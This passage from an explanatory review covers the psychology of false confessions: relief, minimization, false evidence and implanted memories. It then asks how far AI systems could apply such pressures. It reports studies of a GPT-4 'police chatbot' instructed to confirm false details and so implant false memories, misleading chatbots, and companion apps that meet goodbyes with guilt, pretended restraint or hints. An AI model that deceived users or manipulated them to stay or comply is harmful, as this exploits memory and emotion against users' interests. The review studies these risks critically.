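Dolinski and Richard Nawrat tested the second explanation in 1998. In one experiment, some jaywalkers heard a police whistle, turned around and saw no officer. A stranger then asked them to spend ten minutes filling in a questionnaire outdoors on a cold day. They agreed more often than jaywalkers who had heard no whistle and people walking along the sidewalk.

In another experiment, illegally parked drivers found what looked like a ticket under the wiper but was actually a leaflet, in some cases an advertisement for hair-growth shampoo. They were also more willing to answer a questionnaire than drivers who found the leaflet taped to the door or found nothing.

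People who have just broken a rule may agree to a favor out of guilt. A third experiment avoids this problem because its participants had broken no rule. High school students came to a laboratory expecting mild electric shocks. After a couple of minutes, an experimenter told some of them that the study had been postponed and they would throw darts instead. A young woman who seemed unconnected to the experiment then asked each student to help with a charity event for an orphanage. The relieved students agreed most often. Students who still expected shocks agreed less often than students who had never been frightened, so fear alone made people less compliant.

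Dolinski argues that fear triggers a response such as freezing or running away, and that when the danger vanishes people need a moment to switch to another response. During that moment they fall back on habits like agreeing to a polite request. In a 2002 experiment, a man grabbed people by the shoulder as they left a shopping mall, and they turned to see that he was blind and had made a mistake. Of these people, 53% then agreed to fill out a five-minute questionnaire, compared with 30% of people who had not met him. When the blind man also asked how long it was until a certain hour, which took some arithmetic to answer, the rate was again 30%.

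Dolinski concludes that the effect occurs only when people act without reflecting. This conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic took time as well as making people think, and their relief may have faded in that time.

The effect has appeared repeatedly, though all the tests Dolinski describes come from him and his collaborators. None of the tests involved a confession. People were asked for a few minutes of their time, some change or some volunteer work, and they may think harder when more is at stake. In a study by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, people waiting at a photocopier let someone with five copies to make go ahead of them even if his reason explained nothing, but they paid attention to the reason if he had 20. Dolinski replies that relieved people have less capacity to think, however much they want to. As evidence, he reports that they solved fewer arithmetic problems than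 frightened people or people in a neutral mood.

Even if he is right, a lapse of a minute or so can't explain an hour of detailed confession. It might explain the first admission, which would leave the suspect in a much worse position once the lapse ends.

### Attachment

The idea that intermittent kindness creates attachment comes from research on abusive relationships. Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that strong attachments form when one person has much more power than the other and alternates abuse with good treatment. They called this *traumatic bonding*.

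In 1993 Donald Dutton and Susan Painter published a study of 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. The women's attachment to those partners fell by about 27% over the next six months. The total amount of abuse, how intermittent it was and the imbalance of power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at six months. That is a strong association, but the figure combines three factors, so it doesn't show how much alternating abuse with kindness contributed. It also depends on the women's own accounts, and a woman who still misses her partner may remember more of the good times.

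The study measured attachment. It did not measure whether the women gave in to demands or would confess to something. Their relationships had also usually lasted far longer than a police interrogation. Attachment is therefore a poor explanation for a confession after twelve hours. It is a more plausible explanation for prisoners who saw the same interrogator for months, or perhaps for someone who talks with a warm AI persona every day.

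### When the outcome is a confession

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the nearest thing to a controlled test of harsh-then-kind questioning, an experiment by Normile and colleagues. The experimenters accused 314 students of cheating, some truly and some falsely. One group faced false evidence followed by minimization (sympathy and excuses), a second faced the same tactics in the opposite order, and a third faced only direct questions.

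Overall, 70% confessed when the false evidence came first, 63% when minimization came first and 57% under direct questioning. Innocent students confessed more often under either combination than under direct questioning. The contrast and relief explanations both suggest that harshness followed by kindness should work better than the reverse. The confession rate was higher in that order, but if the groups were about the same size, the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

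Kindness by itself seems to produce a lot of compliance. Klaver and colleagues falsely accused 219 students of pressing a forbidden key. According to Catlin and colleagues, students who were told it was only an accident were more than four times as likely to confess as students who were told how much damage they had done. Paton and colleagues falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, and a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one. Oddly, non-leading questions also produced more false confessions than repetitive ones. I would not put much weight on either result, because each of the experiment's eight groups had only about 15 people.

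These findings fit the earlier experiment in which a threatening accusation made students resist more. Some of the compliance attributed to harshness may actually come from the kindness.

### How sympathy suggests leniency

American courts generally exclude confessions that police obtained by explicitly promising leniency, but usually admit those that followed minimization. The North American investigators who estimated the length of their interrogations also said they often used minimization.

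In 1991, Kassin and Karlyn McNall tested whether people infer a promise of leniency when an interrogator hasn't made one. Participants read one of three versions of a murder suspect's interrogation, in which the detective promised leniency, blamed the victim, or did neither. They expected a lighter sentence when he blamed the victim than when he did neither, much as they did when he explicitly promised leniency.

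Kassin and colleagues describe several later studies with similar results. In one, Luke and Alceste found that moral excuses made the crime seem less serious, so people expected a lower sentence even though they did not think the detective had promised anything. In the earlier invented example with k = 0.02, the suspect holds out because the punishment weighs 12 and relief weighs 10. If sympathy persuades him that the punishment would be 30% lighter, its weight falls to 8.4, and he confesses.

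Fred Inbau and his co-authors, who wrote the Reid technique's manual, defend the tactic by arguing that minimization doesn't inherently communicate leniency. They attribute suspects' expectations of leniency to "wishful thinking." John E. Reid and Associates' *Clarifying Misrepresentations of Law Enforcement Interrogation Techniques* (2022) similarly disputes the claim that investigators use minimization to offer leniency.

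Kassin and colleagues reply that neutral readers, who have no reason for wishful thinking, draw the same inference. They add that people routinely remember what a speaker implied as something the speaker said. For example, people who hear that a flimsy shelf "weakened" under some books often recall that it broke. This reply is convincing because, although Inbau is right that minimization is not literally a promise, the risk depends on what suspects conclude from it. Detectives told Brendan Dassey, a Wisconsin teenager, that he had done nothing wrong. He confessed to murder and then asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project.

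### The cheating experiment

Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, tested whether minimization changes what people do. Students solved some logic problems alone and others with a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner asked half of the students for help on a problem they were supposed to solve alone. Students who helped had broken the rules, and the others were innocent. An experimenter who didn't know who had broken the rules then accused each student of sharing answers and asked for a signed confession, repeating the request up to three more times.

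The researchers randomly assigned students to hear minimizing remarks, an explicit deal, both or neither. Students offered the deal were told that signing would probably settle things quickly, although they would have to come back for another session without credit. They were also told that if they refused, the professor in charge would come in and handle the matter as he saw fit. After exclusions, 296 students remained.

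The last two columns of the table, calculated from the confession rates, show what share of confessions would be false if half of the people questioned were innocent, and if one in ten were.

| Tactic | True confessions | False confessions | True ÷ false | False share, half innocent | False share, one in ten innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 | 12% | 1.4% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 | 16% | 2.1% |
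| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 | 18% | 2.4% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 | 33% | 5.2% |

Minimization increased true confessions about 1.8-fold, from 46 to 81, and tripled false confessions, from 6 to 18. The ratio of true to false confessions therefore fell by about 41%, from 7.67 to 4.50. With both tactics, it fell by 74%.

The researchers found no significant difference between the tactics' effects on guilty and innocent people. But even a tactic that puts equal pressure on both can make a confession much weaker evidence of guilt. True confessions started at 46%, so they could only slightly more than double, while false confessions started at 6% and had far more room to multiply.

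The exact ratios are imprecise because each condition probably had about 37 innocent students, so 6% means roughly two people. If one more had confessed, the ratio without either tactic would have been below 6, and if one fewer had, it would have been about 17. The overall increase in confessions under minimization is much better established, because that comparison uses all 296 students (57.4% confessed with it and 34.5% without).

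The experiment also resembles good cop, bad cop more than its design suggests. Every student heard that the professor was annoyed, and the deal made him sound like the worse person to face. Students who got both tactics had a sympathetic experimenter in the room and an angry professor outside it. Of these students, 43% falsely confessed. If the two tactics had multiplied the odds independently, the rate would have been about 36%, a difference of two or three students. The combination was clearly risky, but there is no good evidence that the contrast added to the tactics' separate effects.

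Innocent students rated the pressure to confess at 5.24 out of 10 with minimization and 3.45 without it. Guilty students' ratings did not differ significantly. Outsiders may miss this pressure, because Fallon and Snook found in 2021 that participants who inferred leniency from minimization still considered the tactic respectful, ethical and harmless.

### Compared with information-gathering interviews

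Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments, most of them with American college students, in a *network meta-analysis*, which also uses indirect comparisons. For example, if some experiments compare minimization with direct questioning, and others compare direct questioning with information-gathering interviews, the analysis can estimate how minimization compares with information-gathering.

Kassin and colleagues cite odds ratios for false confessions from this work: 2.61 for minimization compared with direct questioning, and 4.00 for minimization compared with information-gathering. If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, an odds ratio of 4.00 would mean that about 31% confessed under minimization.

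Both estimates need more caution than the review gives them. In the 2024 publication, the comparison with direct questioning is not statistically significant. The comparison with information-gathering is significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 12.5, or from 12% to 58% in the same example. That comparison also depends largely on indirect evidence, and the direct and indirect results in this part of the analysis differ by more than chance would explain.

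The evidence is stronger for accusatorial tactics as a group. Catlin and colleagues found that the odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high with these tactics as with information-gathering (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 10.97), and the direct and indirect evidence agreed. Some experiments with unwelcome results appear never to have been published, but this mainly affects the comparison between accusatorial tactics and direct questioning.

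It is unclear whether accusatorial tactics produce more true confessions, a benefit that might persuade police to accept some extra false ones. Schell-Leugers (2026) cites a 2014 meta-analysis in which both accusatorial and information-gathering methods produced more true confessions than direct questioning. In the newer analysis, which has more than twice as many experiments, only information-gathering methods clearly did. They also produced more true confessions than accusatorial tactics on average, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

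One of the few direct comparisons with minimization supports the same conclusion. Eastwood and colleagues questioned 80 participants using either minimization and justifications or a dialogue-based approach. The two approaches did not differ in true confessions, but minimization produced significantly more false ones. No innocent person in the dialogue group confessed.

### Rapport

Information-gathering interviewers are often friendly too. They try to build *rapport*, a working connection that makes people more willing to talk. Vallano and colleagues reported in 2022 that minimization was particularly effective at producing confessions when the interviewer had built rapport first. Presumably an excuse is more reassuring from someone who seems to be on your side. Catlin and colleagues note that rapport can become a form of minimization if the interviewer falsely makes people believe he is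 working in their interest.

Rapport without that deception looks much safer. Wachi and colleagues had police officers question 234 men, 114 of whom had cheated on a task. Building rapport got more confessions from the cheaters than direct questioning did. None of the 120 innocent men confessed, even when officers emphasized the evidence, so the experiment may not have put enough pressure on innocent people to reveal a difference between the approaches. The innocent men had also refused an invitation to cheat, so they may have been better than average at saying no.

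Huang and Teoh questioned 57 students who had cheated, and got more confessions with rapport centered on the interview's procedure and roles than with rapport centered on a personal bond, so the friendliest kind of rapport isn't necessarily the most useful.

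## Can repeated questioning change what a person believes happened?

False evidence can give an innocent suspect a reason to think he committed the crime, which sympathy does not do even if it persuades him to sign a confession. Gary Gauger, a 41-year-old from Illinois, woke up on the family farm and found that someone had stabbed his parents to death. Detectives falsely told him that they had found blood-soaked clothes in his bedroom and that he had failed a polygraph test. According to Kassin and colleagues, Gauger concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. He spent five years in prison, part of it on death row, for murders that two members of a motorcycle gang had committed.

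A lie about evidence may make a suspect doubt his own memory, or it may just convince him that nobody will ever believe him, and it isn't always clear which has happened. Marty Tankleff, who was 17, found his parents lying unconscious in pools of blood. After hours of accusations and denials, a detective told him that his father had woken up in the hospital and named him as the attacker, and Tankleff broke down and confessed. His father was in fact still in a coma, and he died soon afterward.

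### From compliance to belief

Case studies suggest roughly how an innocent person comes to believe an accusation. He hears from a source he trusts that there is evidence against him. He can't rule out that he did it, perhaps because he was drunk, asleep or in shock at the time. He doesn't remember committing the crime, but he reasons that if the evidence is real, his memory must be wrong. Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith described this loss of confidence in one's memory in 1982, and researchers now call it *memory distrust syndrome*. At this stage a suspect tends to infer his guilt rather than remember it, as Peter Reilly did at first.

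Some people go no further, but others try to picture the crime, often because a questioner asks them to, and the pictures start to feel like memories. Psychologists call this a *source-monitoring error*, because the person remembers an image but forgets that it came from imagination or something the questioner said.

The process depends on the person trusting the source of the claims. Detectives in Israel questioned Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant, on and off for several days. They told him that a murdered girl's blood was on his toolbox and clothing, and he said this was impossible. That night he asked his cellmate whether the police could make up evidence. The cellmate, who was actually an undercover detective, told him they wouldn't. Zadorov, confused by his lack of memory, confessed. A court has since overturned his conviction.

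Suspects are also easier to persuade if they have an explanation for remembering nothing. In the Beatrice Six case, a police psychologist suggested that the suspects had repressed their memories. Long isolation can then prolong suspects' doubts about their own memory, as it may have done in the Iceland case.

Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to change what a person believes happened. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) cites research in which adults and children recalled real events accurately across several interviews. Errors increased when the interviewers combined repetition with suggestion.

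A changed answer doesn't prove that the person's memory has changed. Someone who gives a new answer the third time they are asked may just want the questioner to stop looking disappointed. Gudjonsson's suggestibility scales separately measure how far people yield to leading questions and how far they shift their answers after negative feedback. Yielding is mostly related to memory and thinking, while shifting is more closely related to anxiety and self-esteem.

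### When the victim is a relative

Reilly, Crowe, Gauger and Tankleff all confessed to attacking their own relatives. Bereaved relatives may be especially vulnerable to confessing falsely. In *Coercion, Trauma, and Grief in the Interrogation Room* (January 2026), Drizin, Leo and colleagues examined 22 proven false confessions to murdering a close relative. Police often questioned these suspects within hours of the crime's discovery. In many cases, police mistook grief reactions for signs of guilt and supplied details of the crime that the suspects then repeated in their confessions.

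The cases include both people who confessed without believing the accusation and people who came to believe it. One guess is that relatives find an accusation harder to rule out than strangers do, because they often lived at the scene, found the body, and remember the worst hours of their lives poorly. Many of the 22 cases also involved the usual risk factors, such as long interrogations, lost sleep, threats and false evidence. Without a comparison group of bereaved suspects who didn't confess, we can't tell how much their grief contributed.

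### False evidence in the laboratory

In 1996, Kassin and Kiechel ran the original version of the forbidden-key experiment that Frenda and colleagues later used to study sleep loss. They falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing the key, and the students initially denied it. In some sessions, a woman in the room who secretly worked for the researchers said she had seen the student press it. Her testimony raised the share who signed a confession from 48% to 94%, and a substantial minority of those who signed came to believe they had pressed the key.

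The experiment made belief easy. People hit keys by accident all the time, and nobody can be certain that a finger didn't slip. Signing was also cheap, as we can see from the 48% who signed without any witness. Later experimenters dealt with some of these problems:

- Horselenberg and colleagues still found an effect in 2006 when the confession was supposed to cost participants money.
- Perillo and Kassin used false evidence in 2011 to get innocent students to confess to cheating, which would have broken their university's honor code and is hard to do by accident.
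- Nash and Wade edited video in 2009 so that it appeared to show participants in a gambling game taking money from the bank. Every participant who faced this evidence confessed, and most came to believe they were guilty.

The video result suggests that good enough evidence can override a person's memory of something they did only a short time before.

The meta-analysis by Catlin and colleagues gives a lower estimate of the effect of false evidence. The odds of a false confession with false evidence were 2.88 times as high as with direct questioning and 4.34 times as high as with information-gathering interviews. If 10% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, the first ratio implies that about 24% would confess when shown false evidence. The equivalent odds ratio in the 1996 experiment is about 17, so that result is far from typical. The pooled figures measure confessions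 rather than beliefs, so they don't show how many people changed their minds about what happened.

Some of those confessions come from people who remain sure of their innocence. Perillo and Kassin tested a bluff in which the experimenter said the keystrokes had been recorded, without claiming to know what the recording showed. Innocent people were more likely to confess after hearing this, apparently because they expected the recording to clear them later. Mentioning evidence might therefore make some people doubt their memory, but it can also lead people to confess because they feel safe doing so.

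Kassin and colleagues cite a survey of 87 confession experts, 94% of whom thought the link between false evidence and false confessions was reliable enough to present in court. The US Supreme Court has allowed police to lie about evidence since *Frazier v. Cupp* in 1969, though several state legislatures have passed bills since 2021 to limit when police can deceive young suspects.

### Three interviews about an invented crime

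Most of these experiments take place in one session. Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, interviewed people three times, about a week apart, so their experiment most closely resembles questioning over several sessions.

The researchers first sent questionnaires to the parents or other caregivers of Canadian university students, and picked 60 students who had never had contact with the police. In interviews of about 40 minutes, a researcher asked each student about two events from when they were between 11 and 14. One event had happened and the other was invented, but the researcher said the caregiver had reported the invented one and included true details, such as the name of a friend from that time. For half the students, the invented event was a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon that had led to police contact. For the rest, it was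 an upsetting event such as a dog attack.

Nobody remembered the invented event in the first interview. The researcher encouraged the students to keep trying and had them imagine the event, both in the interviews and at home. By the end of the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students in the crime group (70%) as having a false memory of the crime. In the other group, it was 23 of 30 (77%), so a false memory of a crime was apparently no harder to implant than one of a dog attack.

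Students with a false memory of a crime gave an average of about 72 details, and 11 of the 15 who "remembered" an assault also described their contact with the police. But the students weren't very confident in these memories, rating their confidence at 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for the true event.

The students went from no recall to detailed accounts in about two weeks, which is consistent with being worn down, but every student had three interviews and did the imagination exercises, so the experiment can't show what the second and third interviews added. All 180 interviews were conducted by one interviewer, whom Shaw and Porter describe as extraverted and well trained in police interview tactics. The students had little reason to resist, since they presumably expected no punishment for a teenage theft.

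### Did they remember it or only believe it?

The 70% figure attracted a great deal of attention and then a serious challenge. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, argued that it mixed people who seemed to remember the crime with people who accepted that it had happened and speculated about the details. They had two trained judges classify the interviews again, using Shaw and Porter's criteria and two established schemes that separate memory from belief. These are the results for the 30 students in the crime group:

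| Criteria | False memory | Belief or images without memory | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Porter | 21 (70%) | 3 (10%) | 6 (20%) |
| Lindsay and colleagues, 2004 | 9 (30%) | 13 (43%) | 8 (27%) |
| Scoboria and colleagues, 2017 | 8 (27%) | 13 (43%) | 9 (30%) |

Wade and colleagues also asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the transcripts that Shaw and Porter had counted as false memories, and to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the student was really remembering. The average rating for transcripts that the judges also called memories was 66 in one experiment and 52 in another, compared with 17 and 22 for those the judges had reclassified as beliefs.

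Shaw replied that belief and memory are hard to separate, and that research on internalized confessions treats them as one category. Shaw also questioned the use of judges, since observers are bad at telling true memories from false ones, and argued that participants know best whether they are remembering something. Shaw conceded that reporting belief and memory separately would have been useful.

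The point about judges is fair, but it doesn't rescue the 70%. Shaw and Porter didn't ask the students to say whether they remembered the event or only believed in it. At the end they asked whether the students had believed that they had *forgotten* the event and that it had really happened. Somebody who never remembered anything, but trusted their parents, could honestly say yes. The low confidence ratings also fit belief better than vivid memory. (Other researchers found numerical errors in the 2015 paper, which The Psychologist reports do not change its main findings.)

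About 30% is therefore the better estimate for false memories. The higher figure of around 70% still matters for false confessions, because suspects can confess without remembering anything if they believe the police. It includes students who remembered the invented crime and students who only took it seriously enough to imagine it, though some of them may have been saying what they thought the researcher wanted.

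The same problem affects the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to persuade 24 adults that they had once been lost in a shopping mall as children, and reported false memories in about a quarter of them. A larger replication by Murphy and colleagues in 2023 found false memories in 35% of participants, but Szojka and colleagues point out that only 14% said they remembered the event. In 2024, Andrews and Brewin reanalyzed the replication's data. They excluded people who might have been describing a real experience and counted only those who recalled the central details, which reduced the figure to 4%.

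That is probably too strict. Kimberley Wade and others object that it excludes false memories built partly from other experiences, which is how one would expect them to form. Coders in both the replication and the reanalysis also disagreed with one another fairly often. A pooled analysis of 423 reports from eight implantation studies found false memories in about 30% and acceptance that the event had happened in another 23%. The false memory rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph of the event. A questioner who knows a lot about someone may therefore have an advantage, although the studies differed in other ways too.

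### A chatbot questions witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of a conversational AI. The researchers showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery at a store, then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. One group got no misleading questions. The second answered a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false, such as that the robbers had come by car. The third got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script.

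The fourth group talked to a "police chatbot" running on GPT-4, which also commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm false answers to the five misleading questions and to treat correct ones as inconsistent with the evidence. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

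Everyone then answered questions about the video, and most did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 36.4% of the false details, or 1.8 out of five. This was significantly more than any other group, and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The scripted chatbot group did not differ significantly from the survey group, so putting the questions in a chat window made little difference. Chan and colleagues sometimes misdescribe the 36.4% as the share of *users* who were misled.

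The false memories lasted, but after a week the chatbot's lead over the survey had fallen from about 15 percentage points to about 8, because the survey group made more errors. People who had never seen a misleading question also made more errors. The test itself may have suggested false details to them, since it included questions such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also report greater confidence in false memories after the generative chatbot than in the group without misleading questions. This result is hard to interpret because the averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories. Confidence was scored from 0 to 3, and any false memory they counted must score at least 1, yet one group averaged 0.475. The score therefore partly measures how many people had false memories.

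The bigger limitation is that only the generative chatbot gave feedback. A human interviewer, or a simple program with prewritten replies, might have had the same effect by telling people that the evidence agreed or disagreed with them. Earlier research had found that confirming feedback from human interviewers strengthens false memories. The experiment also can't show whether people remembered a tattoo or believed a police system that said there was one. And because the researchers told the chatbot to mislead people, the results concern how well it does this, not how likely it is to do it unprompted.

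### What later AI studies added

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) revisits two of the same researchers' questions, whether conversation matters and whether the AI has to pose as the police. In the study, 180 people read a news-style article. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot mixed false points in with true ones.

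*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who had talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. The misleading summary produced only slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, a difference that could easily be chance. The honest chatbot didn't have the same effect as the misleading one, so chatting with an AI doesn't harm memory in general. The harm seems to come from combining conversation with false information.

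The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they remembered correctly, which resembles a mild form of memory distrust. In the robbery experiment, confidence in true memories hardly changed. But each group in the chatbot study had only 36 people, the researchers tested them right away, and the articles weren't about the participants' own lives.

In ordinary use, nobody has told the AI to mislead. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to ordinary use, 28 people watched a 36-second robbery video and wrote a witness statement with GPT's help. Some used the default version, and others used one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. People using the default version sometimes asked it for details they might have missed, which was risky because GPT hadn't seen the video. In that group, people who felt they had understood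 the event clearly tended to trust GPT more. With the protocol, people's sense of how clear their memory was matched their actual recall more closely. This is an encouraging sign that interview design matters, but the study was very small and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether GPT made anyone's memory worse.

None of these studies tried to convince people that they had done something themselves, and none involved repeated conversations with the AI. An AI can also change people's beliefs without changing their memories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where people sent only four or five messages on average. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how people and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs.

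Some evidence suggests an AI would be better at changing people's beliefs than at forcing them to comply. Kassin and Wrightsman based their types of false confession partly on an older distinction between *normative influence*, in which people go along with others to be accepted, and *informational influence*, in which they treat what others say as evidence. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews the research and finds that artificial agents reliably exert informational influence, particularly on difficult tasks, but exert normative influence only under some conditions. Robots and avatars generally failed to make people conform on easy line-judging tasks like Asch's unless they seemed strongly human. Working out what one did on a half-remembered night years ago is much harder than comparing lines, so people may be more willing to take an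 AI's word for it.

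## Which of these pressures can an AI apply without holding anyone in custody?

Each pressure in an interrogation depends on controlling something different, such as whether the person can leave, when they sleep, whom they see, what happens to them afterwards, or only what they hear.

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, from coercion, which relies on "irresistible incentives" such as a threat of violence. They consider current AI incapable of physical coercion. An interrogation usually combines persuasion with at least the coercion of being held, so the table lists each pressure separately. Entries marked "Inference" are based on evidence about human questioners or on reasoning, rather than on studies of AI.

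| Pressure | What the questioner must control | When an AI could apply it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about what happened | What the person hears from a source they trust | By conversation alone | Experiments with chatbots |
| Sympathy and excuses | Nothing outside the conversation | By conversation alone | Inference |
| Repeated requests | Whether the person comes back | By conversation alone, until the person leaves for good | Inference |
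| Relief in return for giving in | Other ways of getting relief | Only when leaving is costly | Inference |
| Harshness alternating with kindness | Whether the person stays through the harshness | Only when leaving is costly | Mostly inference |
| Tiredness from the questioning | Breaks | Only when leaving is costly | Inference |
| Threatened consequences | Something the person wants to keep | Only when leaving is costly | Mostly inference |
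| Less contact with other people | The person's time and attention | Only when leaving is costly | Interviews with users of AI companions |
| Complete isolation | Doors, visitors, telephones | Depends on custody, or on the person believing in it | Inference |
| Enforced loss of sleep or food | The person's body | Depends on custody, or on the person believing in it | Inference |

Relief is in the middle of the table because any tedious conversation makes people want it to end, but a chatbot user can get that relief by leaving. In the earlier invented example with k = 0.03, ending the questioning was worth 10 to the suspect and the distant punishment weighed 8.4, so confessing had a net value of 1.6. If the suspect could have walked out with no drawbacks, leaving would have been worth the full 10. Confessing becomes the better choice only if the drawbacks of leaving weigh more than 8.4.

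So a person who is free to leave will give in only if leaving seems worse at the time. Leaving would have to seem very bad to make someone confess to murder, but slight embarrassment about ending the conversation might be enough to make them agree to a small favor.

### The user can close the window

The strongest objection to comparing an AI with an interrogator is that the AI's user can leave. Nearly all the people in the case record were in custody or believed they couldn't leave. Leaving also weakens the other pressures, because someone who closes the chat can sleep, ask a friend whether the AI's claim makes sense, or look it up. A chatbot user can stay away for as long as they like, whereas English law guarantees a detained suspect eight hours of rest in 24.

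Repeating a request also works on fewer people when they can leave. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that everyone still in the conversation has a 5% chance of giving in to each request, and that a fixed share of those who refuse then leave for good. If p is the chance of giving in and q is the share of refusers who leave, the share who ever give in is p / (p + q − pq). If nobody leaves, everyone gives in eventually. If 10% of refusers leave after each request, about 34% ever give in. If half leave, fewer than 10% do, even if the questioner continues for years.

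People usually leave chatbot conversations without saying goodbye, so the chatbot has no farewell to respond to. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations and found farewells in only 12% to 23% of conversations, although people said goodbye more often in longer ones.

The objection holds for someone using a chatbot they don't care about. It is weaker if people hesitate to leave, come back afterwards, or would lose something by leaving.

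### Companion apps that argue with a goodbye

De Freitas and his co-authors tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations with each app. In each one, they had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They checked the replies for emotional appeals, such as suggestions that the user was leaving too soon or had hurt the companion.

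On five of the six apps, the share of replies with such an appeal ranged from 13.5% (Chai) to 59% (PolyBuzz). The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The abstract wrongly gives the overall rate as 37% of 1,200 "real farewells." The rate across all six apps is 31%, and the 37.4% figure leaves out Flourish. The farewells also came from the researchers, not from real users.

The audit can't show whether the companies intended this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular fictional characters, some of whom may have been designed to be dramatic or possessive. The appeals came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

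In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

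| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

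Every appeal kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply, but the most effective one added only 82 seconds on average. The paper's headline claim of "up to 14×" more engagement appears to refer to messages, since time spent rose about sixfold.

Staying in the conversation also doesn't mean giving in. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered an appeal, and in 75% the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and some of them reassured the companion as they left. The participants had said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so we don't know how much they wanted to leave.

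Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five appeals. Guilt and enjoyment had no detectable role. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. All these conversations were with a new companion, though, and the researchers acknowledge that guilt might matter more in a close relationship.

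As the last column shows, pretended restraint and claims of need made people much more inclined to quit, while the hint didn't. A police suspect has to sit through the harsh part of a good cop, bad cop routine, but an app's user may leave and never return for the kind part. So pressures that don't feel like pressure are the most likely to last when people are free to leave.

### When leaving costs something

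An AI can apply pressure through attachment, because someone who has grown fond of an AI companion loses it by leaving. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. Seven had broken up with the AI, and five of them later went back. One woman said she couldn't stay away for even a few days and compared the relationship to taking drugs.

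In the invented example, fewer than 10% ever gave in when half of the refusers left for good after each request. If five in seven of the people who left came back for the next request, about 27% would give in.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities that discuss AI companions. Other participants left without much trouble once their exams were over or they had recovered from a breakup with a human partner. Most also thought the relationship had been good for them. A user who goes back to a companion they miss gives it another chance to ask for something, though going back isn't itself compliance.

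Guilt can also make it harder to leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes Replika users who felt ashamed of "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle, and reports that some companions told users they feared this or found it hurtful. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), no major companion platform has deliberately designed a way to end the relationship. A person may stay attached even after the pleasure fades. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes research at the UK's AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

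An employee whose manager requires them to answer an AI system can't end the conversation without risking their job. The system wouldn't have to make threats, because the employer already controls their pay. This is an inference, and the effect would depend on the employer's rules. An employee who can take the matter to a human manager has a way to get out of the conversation without quitting.

**A service with no other provider.** People may also have to deal with an AI to get something they need, such as a welfare payment. Researchers have measured a similar case, debt collection, where a borrower can hang up on the caller but still owes the money.

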